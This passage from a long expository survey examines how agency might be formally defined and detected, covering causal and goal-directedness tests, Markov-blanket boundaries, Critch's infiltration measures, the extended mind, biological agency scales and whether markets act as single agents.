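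Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means of getting it. The procedure outputs a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that this diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents know about every change and respond to it in the best way.

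The test also requires someone to separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from the mechanisms that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is. Ryan Carey, commenting below zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), noted that this works well when a model already divides the variables neatly. Physical systems don't come with that division. An appendix to the paper shows how the division can arise when a situation repeats. Whatever stays fixed across many rounds is a mechanism, and whatever varies within a round is an ordinary variable.

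Humans pass the causal test easily because they can adjust their behavior when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. A company passes if it would set a different price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The thermostat alone fails because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, an AI system that no longer learns after training generally fails, although the training process that produced it passes.

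### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a pattern of behaviour π and a goal U, maximum entropy goal-directedness is

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | what D depends on) − log(1/k) ) ].

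The sum runs over the decisions D, each with k options, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. Each m is a model of how something pursuing U might behave. For every level of success, the set of models includes the most random behaviour that achieves that level. Taking the maximum selects the model that best predicts the system's behaviour.

In the paper's running example, a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between these scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, as would one that always avoided it. A system that can't affect the goal scores zero.

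We can score the thermostats the same way. Suppose half the readings are cold, and the goal is a comfortable room. The working thermostat always makes the right choice and scores 0.69 per reading. The broken one is right half the time and scores 0. But if the goal is a room as hot as possible, the broken thermostat scores 0.69, so a search for its best-fitting goal will find this one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a system behaves deterministically and we count its own actions as possible goals, it always gets the maximum score.

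*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a related score, which measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from a random draw among all policies.

### Looking inside the system

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a full description of a system's internal states and look for a decision problem it could be solving, with hidden facts, observations, actions and rewards. For the system to count as solving the problem, each internal state must correspond to a belief about the hidden facts, and every new observation must change that belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The system's output must also be the best action given that belief.

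In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that a hidden condition holds. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. If the number is 0.5, one observation raises it to 0.648 and the other lowers it to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires. The beliefs don't have to be true, because the test doesn't involve the actual environment.

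As a yes-or-no test, this is very permissive. Any machine whose current state and input fully determine its next state can pass. The hidden fact can be the machine's own state, each state can correspond to certainty about that fact, and the reward can go to whatever the machine does in that state. Both conditions then hold, much as in McGregor and colleagues' proof that every system has some goal-directed reading. The interesting result is therefore which decision problems fit, and Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system paired with a particular decision problem.

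Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, classify systems by how they transform their inputs. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes in response to the system's own activity. A Class III system applies its rule Tₜ to the input Iₜ to produce the output Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], then updates the rule to Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

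This last qualification matters because the simulated Class III example is a memristor with added feedback that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. A memristor is a small electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Thermostats fall short of Class III, although the paper classifies them inconsistently. It puts thermostats in Class I, even those with adjustable thresholds, but lists simple on-off thermostats among its Class II examples.

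### The verdicts compared

A dagger marks a verdict from the paper that proposed the test. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions to the cases. In the last column, "yes" means only that the criterion does not rule the system out.

| Case | Checklist | Agent or device | Causal test | Goal-directedness score | Fits a decision problem | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | Device† | No† | 0, unless its path counts as a choice | Yes, trivially | No |
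| Working thermostat | Only if the owner's setting is its goal | Borderline† | Alone, no†; with its designers, yes† | Maximum for comfort | Yes | No† |
| Broken thermostat | No | Device | No | 0 for comfort, maximum for heat | Yes, trivially | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Borderline | Alone, no; with its ancestry, yes | Above 0 for food | Yes, if deterministic | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Agent | Yes† | Above 0 for many goals | Yes, if deterministic | Yes† |
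| Company | Yes | Agent | Yes† | Above 0 for profit | Yes, if deterministic | Yes |

The definitions give the most conflicting results for the working thermostat. The goal-directedness score measures only how well behaviour fits a goal, and the thermostat's behaviour fits one perfectly. The thermostat fails the causal test and the Class III criterion because both require something about it to change, and its rule is fixed. The comparison of descriptions is close because the rule is as short as the goal. AlphaGo's policy network also follows a fixed rule, but the rule is very long, so the network counts as an agent in that comparison. It still fails the causal test once training has ended.

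The bacterium passes one test of adaptation and fails another. Many bacteria become less sensitive to a chemical when they are surrounded by it, so their own activity changes their response, as Class III requires. But if a chemical that attracts a bacterium became poisonous, the cell would probably keep swimming towards it. Over many generations, selection would favour cells that stayed away, so the verdict changes if we include the process that produced the bacterium.

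Rocks get a high score only when the modeller treats physical possibilities as options. If rolling up, down and sideways count as a rock's options, and its goal is to get as low as possible, it takes the best option every time. The causal test excludes rocks because they would roll the same way even if being low no longer achieved anything.

The definitions mostly agree about people and companies, which adapt to new information in many situations. They may still disagree about how many agents a company contains. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies agents by their separate goals, and when a human and a robot share a goal, it wrongly merges them into one agent. If everyone at a company cared only about its profits, the procedure would presumably identify the company as a single agent and fail to identify the individual employees.

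### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude from such cases that we can attribute agency only relative to a frame. They argue for this by going through the four conditions on the checklist one by one.

Individuality depends on where we draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

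Which variables count as decisions or goals depends on what else the causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the goal. It labels the thermometer the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the model leaves out the readings.

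Whether a system has a goal depends on which goals we take seriously, because every system with outputs fits some goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A system that follows a fixed rule adapts if any change in its output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

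Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on these choices, which they call arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depended on these choices, it would be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

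### Whether the frames translate

Velocity is relative to a frame but still objective, so both sides are too quick to infer that whatever is relative to a frame is not objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct, but anyone who knows one of them and the train's speed can calculate the other. At everyday speeds, all observers also agree on how fast the passenger is moving relative to the seats. The choice of frame in physics is harmless because converting between frames loses no information.

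Kenton and colleagues give two rules of this kind for agency, which apply when we drop variables from a model. If we leave out a goal, its label passes to the variables that directly affect it, and if we leave out a decision, its label passes to the variables it directly affects. We can therefore work out the labels in the smaller thermometer models from the full one, so the three models don't contradict each other. Changing the variables also doesn't always create an agent. For example, if X causes Y and Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, the model has no agents with or without Y.

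Unlike the rule for velocity, this translation works in only one direction, because someone who has only the thermometer and its readings cannot recover the blueprint. Kenton and colleagues leave a general account of dropping variables to future work.

MacDermott and colleagues prove another partial rule. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. A system that steers towards a result next week must therefore also appear to steer towards something tomorrow. This limits how far two observers' scores can diverge, but neither observer can use it to calculate the other's score.

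The observers who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts are asking different questions, so their dispute doesn't need a translation between frames. A working thermostat adjusts its output to the temperature, but it doesn't adjust its rule if the heater starts to cool the room. Both statements are true in every frame, and the observers disagree only when they ask whether the thermostat "adapts" without saying to what. We could report the two facts separately and drop the word, but anyone deciding which systems to treat as agents would still have to choose which fact matters.

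Other choices have no translation rule. In Orseau and colleagues' method, the observer must choose how heavily to penalise a description for the computing it requires. Without a penalty, a device description can contain a complete planning program, so it never scores worse than the agent description by more than the length of that program, however much behaviour we observe. With a penalty, the device description is penalised for its planning but the agent description is not, and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, but we could not determine whether doubling is the right amount by observing the system.

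## Drawing the line between an agent and its surroundings

Most formal tests of agency start with a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings. A machine looking for people in raw data would have to make that separation itself. The usual proposal is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for the more modest purpose of simplifying probability calculations.

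### Markov blankets

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain the idea with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. The alarm detects movement, which may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to call if they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when the alarm is silent. Arrows run from causes to effects:

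```
burglar ──► movement ◄── cat
               │
               ▼
             alarm ◄── power surge
             │   │
             ▼   ▼
  Gloria calls   John calls ◄── tinnitus
```

The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Once we know the state of both, news about the burglar or Gloria doesn't change the probability that John will call.

The blanket of the movement is larger. It contains the movement's causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the power surge). The surge belongs there because, once we know the alarm has sounded, learning whether there was a surge changes the probability of movement. Suppose movement and surges are independent, each has a 10 per cent chance, and either one always triggers the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If we then learn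 there was a surge, the probability drops back to 10 per cent, and if we learn there wasn't, it rises to 100.

### Critch's definition of a boundary

The alignment researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapts blankets to living things. At each moment, he divides the state of the whole world into four parts:

- the interior, V (Critch calls it the viscera);
- the active boundary, A, which the interior mainly controls, such as the movements of the hands and mouth;
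- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the retina;
- the environment, E.

The environment should affect the interior only through the passive boundary, and the interior should affect the environment only through the active boundary. The interior and boundary together must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement. This last condition helps distinguish an agent from a rock, which also has a reasonably clear boundary, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out.

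No real boundary is perfect. Viruses get in without anyone perceiving them, and electrical activity in the brain leaks out. Critch therefore calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket and measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about X by observing Y, or about Y by observing X.

Infiltration = Agg over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

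Exfiltration = Agg over t of I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration measures how much the environment helps us predict what a person will think and do next, when we already know their present thoughts, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration measures how much a person's inner state helps us predict what happens around them, when we already know their actions, perceptions and surroundings. A device that read minds and acted on what it found would cause exfiltration.

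Suppose a hidden transmitter can control a woman's next yes-or-no decision without her sensing anything, and is equally likely to be set to yes or no. If it always works, infiltration is 1 bit per step. If it has a 10% chance of working at each step, and her own state and senses determine the decision when it fails, infiltration is about 0.05 bits per step.

"Agg" combines the values from each step, and Critch allows either an average or a maximum. If the transmitter takes over completely at only one step in a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. A machine that used the average might treat a single act of mind control as negligible.

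Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, may open up to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision-making leads it to open, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified account of Critch's work, drops this distinction and defines a violation as any infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. By that definition, a surgeon violates the boundary of a patient who asked for the operation.

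### Whether respect for boundaries is an arbitrary norm

Critch conjectures that when living systems form colonies, they tend to settle on protocols for respecting each other's boundaries. His reason is that norms everyone can state are easier to agree on, and any sufficiently capable observer could understand the mutual information and causation that define a boundary. Respect for boundaries would then be less arbitrary than most human preferences, such as a preference for jazz, which means little to a creature without ears. A machine might also learn to respect boundaries without first learning what people want. Critch calls the idea speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

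A shared vocabulary can't support the conjecture by itself, because "maximise infiltration" uses the same terms as "minimise infiltration". Most of the support would have to come from the prediction about colonies, which nobody has proved. Observers get the same figure for infiltration only if they divide the world into the same four parts.

One commenter on Critch's post thinks that people have come to treat a good coordination tool as an end in itself. The commenter also asks when a baby acquires a boundary, and how a dying person's boundary fades over the years. The definition allows for degrees, so it could presumably describe both cases, but it has no threshold for how much leakage is too much.

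### Whether blankets are real edges

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds, roughly, that living things persist by avoiding states that would be surprising for creatures of their kind. He and others have used blankets to mark where cells, minds and even biospheres end. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets used this way "Friston blankets", and distinguish them from "Pearl blankets", which are only tools for calculating with a model. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains.

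Much of this work goes back to Friston's 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, in which particles drift through a fluid and affect their neighbours. Friston recorded which particles had an electrochemical effect on which others, took the eight most densely connected as the interior, and traced their Markov blanket. When plotted, the blanket surrounds the interior like a cell membrane. But Friston chose the number eight and left the Newtonian forces between particles out of the record. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would also have changed the record.

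Bruineberg and colleagues also apply the method to the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we treat the motor command as the interior, its blanket includes those neurons. It also includes their other cause, the hammer, just as the movement's blanket included the power surge, so the method makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary.

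Critch's version avoids this result because it predicts each state from its causes, which does not involve weighing two causes of a known effect. It is still open to Bruineberg and colleagues' more general objection that conditional independence is relative to a model. A finer model of the reflex would put the tendon between the hammer and the neurons. We could keep refining it until the brain's only contact with the world was the chemicals at the nearest synapse. To pick the right blanket, we need a reason to prefer one model, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the blanket adds much once we have that reason.

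Critch's measures also depend on the probability we assign to each possible history of the world. A glider alone on an empty Game of Life grid has no infiltration, because nothing around it ever changes. We can only learn whether its boundary is robust if other shapes sometimes hit it, and we have to choose how often that happens.

In one of the more than thirty commentaries published with the article, Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff defend realism without literalism, the view that a model can be approximately true of a real boundary even if no organism literally contains a Markov blanket. They agree that scientists choose where to put the blanket in a model, but argue that the choice isn't arbitrary, because it depends on what the scientists want to explain. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see a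 continuum between the two kinds of blanket. A researcher can start with the blanket as a convenient tool and add detail, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane, until the model amounts to specific claims about causes.

Another commentator argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary. The philosopher Andy Clark had already taken a similar view in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He holds that blankets in living things are nested and movable, and that the one we emphasise depends on what we are trying to explain.

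These replies make a good case that a boundary can be real even though a modeller had to choose it, but they are less helpful for a machine that has to make the choice. An immunologist, a neuroscientist and a tax inspector may each have good reasons to draw a different boundary around the same woman, and a machine told to protect her needs a way to choose between them.

Aguilera and Buckley argue in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (2022) that the parts of living systems influence each other so pervasively that true Markov blankets would be highly unusual. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space. This better suits organisms without sharp boundaries, but anyone who needs a definite boundary must then choose a cut-off.

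### Agents that move and replace their matter

In 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised an objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, to treating Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents. Suppose the variables in a causal diagram describe small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it has to cover both possible paths or neither. As *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* puts it, we must either include some empty air or miss some grasshopper. We could instead give the grasshopper a single variable that follows it wherever it goes, but then we would have to identify the agent before drawing the blanket.

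Demski withdrew the objection after Wentworth replied below the post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. Wentworth pointed out that a blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside and outside independent, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is", and doesn't have to be a set of variables from the original diagram. Demski accepted that he had tied the blanket to the causal diagram more closely than necessary.

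The repair has a drawback. Critch needs to know which parts of a boundary carry influence inwards and which outwards, and Demski later noted that a quantity with no particular place in a causal diagram may not provide this information. Wentworth also conceded that the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is. One commenter suggests building a second, coarser causal model on top of the first, so that every intervention on the grasshopper corresponds to some intervention on the small regions.

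Organisms also replace the matter they are made of. In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Kathryn Nave notes that a slime mould can replace its entire cell membrane in about four to ten minutes. A blanket made of particular molecules would disappear long before the organism did. Wentworth's kind of blanket can survive this, because "the surface" may refer to different molecules at different times. Nave's deeper complaint is that the formalism takes the organism's structure as given, although the organism stays alive only by constantly rebuilding it.

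### Searching for agents in unlabelled data

In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke released a program called Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which tries to find agents in recordings of variables that carry no labels. He tested it on simulated worlds containing simple machines that sense, update an internal state and act. The program works as follows:

1. It discards variables that show too little activity.
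2. It sorts the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting variables together when they share a lot of information.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and tries again.
5. It labels the variables in each successful cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treats everything else as external.

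When machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one agent. Zarncke considers this reasonable because such machines are not independent. But two parents who share a home, a bank account and the care of a sick child also affect each other all day, and a strict test might count them as one agent. If a value target gave every agent an equal say, the parents would then get one vote, while two neighbours who lived alone would get two. Allowing more leakage would separate the parents, but with enough leakage the program could also split one person into several loosely connected parts.

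It also merged solar panels that stood in different places but responded identically to the sun. This surprised Zarncke at first, although it follows from the method, since panels that always do the same thing share all their information. People are never that similar, but they may look similar in a poor recording. Thousands of commuters might form a single cluster if the data contained only when they left home. An experimenter could tell two panels apart by covering one with a cloth, or two commuters by delaying one of them, but recordings alone may not contain any such event. Even if two people did behave identically, most of us would still say that hurting both was worse than hurting one.

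The program also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke redesigned his simulated machines to avoid rare changes. This tendency could be a serious limitation with people, whose firmest commitments may not change at all during a recording. The program can't yet find agents in real-world data, partly because the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of variables.

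### Notebooks and phones

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a mind can extend beyond the skin. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. It is always available and easy to consult, and he trusts its contents without hesitation. Gertler explains that Clark and Chalmers extend the same reasoning to processing, so a calculator that someone always carries and uses may be part of how that person thinks. Critics answer that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people interpret them.

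Blankets don't settle this dispute, because we can draw the boundary either at Otto's skin, in which case he perceives the notebook through his eyes, or around Otto and the notebook together. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett argue more generally in their commentary that the formalism is compatible with both a mind that ends at the skull and one that extends into the world.

But the choice makes a large difference to a machine instructed to leave people's boundaries intact. Suppose that while Otto sleeps, someone replaces the museum's address in his notebook with one of four others, chosen at random. If the notebook is part of Otto, the forger has changed his interior without going through his senses, and infiltration is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the notebook is part of his environment, infiltration is zero, because the false address will reach him through his eyes when he reads it in the morning,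 as a false street sign would.

In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto's nephew persuades him to move his notes to a laptop. A laptop or phone meets the three conditions about as well as paper, but companies and strangers can also write to it. If a phone is part of its owner, every unrequested message and overnight update is infiltration, and a machine that strictly respected people's boundaries would have to block them all. If it isn't, the machine could rewrite the owner's calendar and contacts without crossing any boundary.

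Moving the line outwards would protect Otto's notes but wouldn't protect him from lies. Whatever someone tells him comes in through his ears, so a successful deception causes no infiltration. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objects that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can reach you only through your senses. To rule out deception, the machine would also need an account of which influences Otto would accept if he understood them, and that depends on what he wants.

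## Placing cells, thermostats, organisms and markets on a scale of agency

Otto clearly wants things, but it is less clear whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar does. Some biologists and philosophers think agency comes in degrees, so the bacterium has some, though much less than Otto. Others think a system has none until it crosses some threshold. If agency were a single quantity, a machine could at least rank systems by it, even if someone else had to decide how much a system needs to count as an agent.

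### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it facing a new, more or less random direction. Most bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration between their two ends, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains, so they compare the present with the recent past. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* and *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describe the mechanism:

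1. When the cell swims into a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the sugar galactose, more of its surface receptors detect it.
2. The receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA's job is to attach phosphate to a second protein, CheY.
3. CheY carrying phosphate makes the cell's motors reverse, which causes a tumble. With less of it about, the run lasts longer.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme adds methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity. The tags serve as a memory of the recent concentration, so only a further rise will prolong the next run.

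According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the bacterial chemotaxis system can respond when the number of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.3 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. Half its runs go in each direction, so each pair of runs brings the cell 0.3 × 20 = 6 micrometres closer and takes 2.5 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for two tumbles. The cell approaches the sugar at about 2.4 micrometres per second without ever steering towards it.

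The case for a continuum is that cells already have sensing, memory and correction, and animals have more elaborate versions of each. Evolution presumably built those versions through many small changes, which leaves no obvious place to draw a line. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) hold that there is no life without agency, and describe several levels above the basic one. The philosopher Samir Okasha also arranges concepts of agency in a series, summarised by Moss (2024) in *Concepts of Agency*. The series runs from a concept that includes any action with an internal source to one that requires the action to express a prior intention.

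### Ranking systems by the size of their goals

The biologist Michael Levin has proposed ranking systems by their "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time covered by the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it over a few seconds. A dog's goals extend to its neighbourhood and the near future, while a person's may concern the whole planet or people not yet born.

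Levin also thinks that groups of cells can have goals, such as a particular body shape. Some of his best evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut the heads and tails off planarians and soaked the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks the channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. They then moved the pieces to plain water, where about a quarter grew a head at each end instead of the usual head and tail. Most of the rest looked normal. Weeks later the team cut these normal-looking worms again, without further treatment, and about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The team had not changed the worms' genes, but the normal-looking worms had an altered pattern of voltage across their cells. The team concluded that this pattern stored the alternative body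 plan.

Levin compares such a voltage pattern to the set-point of a thermostat. The experiment is good evidence that something besides the genes records which shape to grow. It is weaker evidence that the tissue has a goal, because a chemical system with two stable states could behave the same way if the treatment left it able to settle into either. The word "goal" would be useful if experimenters who read the voltage pattern could predict and reset the final shape without tracing each cell.

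Levin's scale puts people near the top. The philosopher Don Ross starts instead from simple systems governed by goals and feedback, such as insects. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he argues that philosophers should take these systems, rather than competent adults, as the model of agency, because we would then apply the concept more consistently. On his view, people are agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are.

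In later work Ross explains that an insect has much the same preferences throughout its life, whereas a person's change with age, company and circumstances. In this respect an insect is more like a thermostat left at one setting than a person is. A machine trained to recognise agents by their steady goals might therefore identify insects as agents more easily than it identifies people.

### Accounts with a threshold

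In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a test based on self-maintenance. Something is a candidate for having goals if it could keep itself going and reproduce for a time after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Free-living cells, most organisms and honeybee colonies pass. Genes fail. Most tissues and organs also fail, because a surgeon would have to reconnect them to a blood supply. On this view, any goal we attribute to a heart belongs to the animal.

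Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that choosing the "normal environment" is partly arbitrary, and for planarian tissue much can depend on that choice. A piece of planarian in a pond can regrow into a whole worm, which may later reproduce by tearing itself in two. The tissue in Levin's experiment therefore arguably passes a test that a human liver fails.

A second kind of threshold concerns where the goals come from. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, excludes thermostats and guided missiles because their designers gave them their goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree about thermostats and distinguish four conditions:

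- Autonomy: the system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its membrane.
- Goal-directedness: it tends towards states that keep it viable.
- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of what has not yet happened, using an internal organisation that it produces and maintains.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

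In the main biological route they describe, each condition builds on the one before. But they reject a single scale, because machines, groups and organisms that depend on a host can meet some conditions without meeting others. Their ordering is only partial. One system ranks above another if it has every feature of the other and at least one more. If each has a feature the other lacks, neither ranks higher.

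Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also require something inside the system, but they treat agency as a matter of degree. A swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, unlike one dragged out by a current, because the larger structures directing the movement are in the swimmer's own brain. More layers of internal control generally mean more agency. A rock has almost none, a bacterium has some and a dung beetle has more. A hurricane also has some, because its overall rotation shapes its eye.

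Babcock and McShea also conclude that a bacterium has more agency where there is no sugar gradient. A gradient partly directs its movements, but without one its own machinery directs them entirely. They accept that the bacterium may then starve, since they don't think more agency is always better. They expect the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance, to deny that this aimless swimming is agency.

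### Whether biological agency can be measured

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that biologists should do without the concept of agency for most organisms, because natural selection and physical mechanisms already explain what it is supposed to explain. They say that attributing goals on the basis of behaviour alone is circular and produces the wrong goals. Animals reliably die, for example, but death is not their goal. Saying that a wound heals because the body pursues healing does not explain why some wounds fail to heal, and no experiment can remove the body's "agency" while leaving its cells as they were.

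They also object to the continuum, arguing that although flight evolved gradually, it doesn't help to describe the wingless ancestors of birds as flying to a lesser degree. This is a fair warning against assuming that every precursor of a trait has a little of it. But agency could still vary in degree among things that have it, just as some birds fly much better than others.

Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that agency is a phenomenon to be explained and doesn't compete with mechanism. Biologists can describe each electron transfer in photosynthesis, and they still use the concept of photosynthesis. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't let us predict which way a particular hare will turn or whether a tired fox will give up. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine for *Is Life Just Different?*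 (2026) that her account involves only physical processes and that the existence of agency is a testable hypothesis.

Ball's comparison answers the objection that a higher-level concept must be redundant. It helps less with measurement, because botanists can measure photosynthesis by the oxygen a leaf gives off, but biologists have no agreed way to measure agency. Henry Potter, who works with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that developing measures for different dimensions of agency would be the main way to make the concept scientific.

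López-Díaz and Gershenson offer provisional measures in reply to DiFrisco and Gawne. One is an index that compares two predictions of a system's next action. The first prediction uses the system's present inputs, surroundings, history and condition. The second adds internal variables that may represent future possibilities. If the first is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the index is 0.10. Experimenters must then disrupt those variables and check whether the system acts less well, while controlling for general damage. A system could fail this test, so the charge that agency can have no measurable content looks too strong. But nobody has yet shown that the index helps predict anything that ordinary biology does not already predict.

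### When a market acts like one agent

*Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* (Zarncke, 2026) uses markets to test how precise our concept of agency is. When a government caps a price, queues and side payments appear, and when a currency collapses, people trade in goods or foreign money. Zarncke asks whether a system persists and adapts, whether its past affects its future in ways that no single participant explains, whether different interventions produce different structured responses, and whether it recovers from disruption. He does not reach a confident verdict on whether markets are agents.

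A river might pass all four tests. It persists through droughts, its bed preserves the effects of past floods, it responds differently to a dam and a dredger, and it often returns to its old course. Resisting a disturbance is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A stricter test, which economists have studied in detail, is whether a market's purchases look like those of one shopper with consistent preferences.

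Suppose Ann and Ben buy only bread and books. Ann spends 80 per cent of her income on bread, and Ben spends 20 per cent. If each has £100, they spend £80 + £20 = £100 on bread, like a single shopper who spends half of £200 on it. If £50 of Ann's income goes to Ben instead, they spend £40 + £30 = £70 on bread, like a shopper who spends 35 per cent of £200 on it, although prices, total income and both people's tastes are unchanged.

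In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when this can't happen. At given prices p, each person's demand must have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the person's income and b is the same for everyone. People may buy different things, but they must all spend an extra pound in the same way. Adding up the demands gives a total that depends only on prices and total income, so it doesn't matter who has the money. Real people rarely meet this condition, since rich and poor households spend an extra pound quite differently.

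Without such a condition, rational consumers can together produce nearly any pattern of market demand, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s. The pattern must vary smoothly enough, depend only on relative prices and balance the value of what people buy against what they sell. The proof needs at least as many consumers as goods and leaves out prices close to zero. A market made up of consistent people can therefore seem to prefer A to B at one set of prices and B to A at another. The theorem shows that individual rationality is not enough to prevent such reversals, but not that real markets behave this way.

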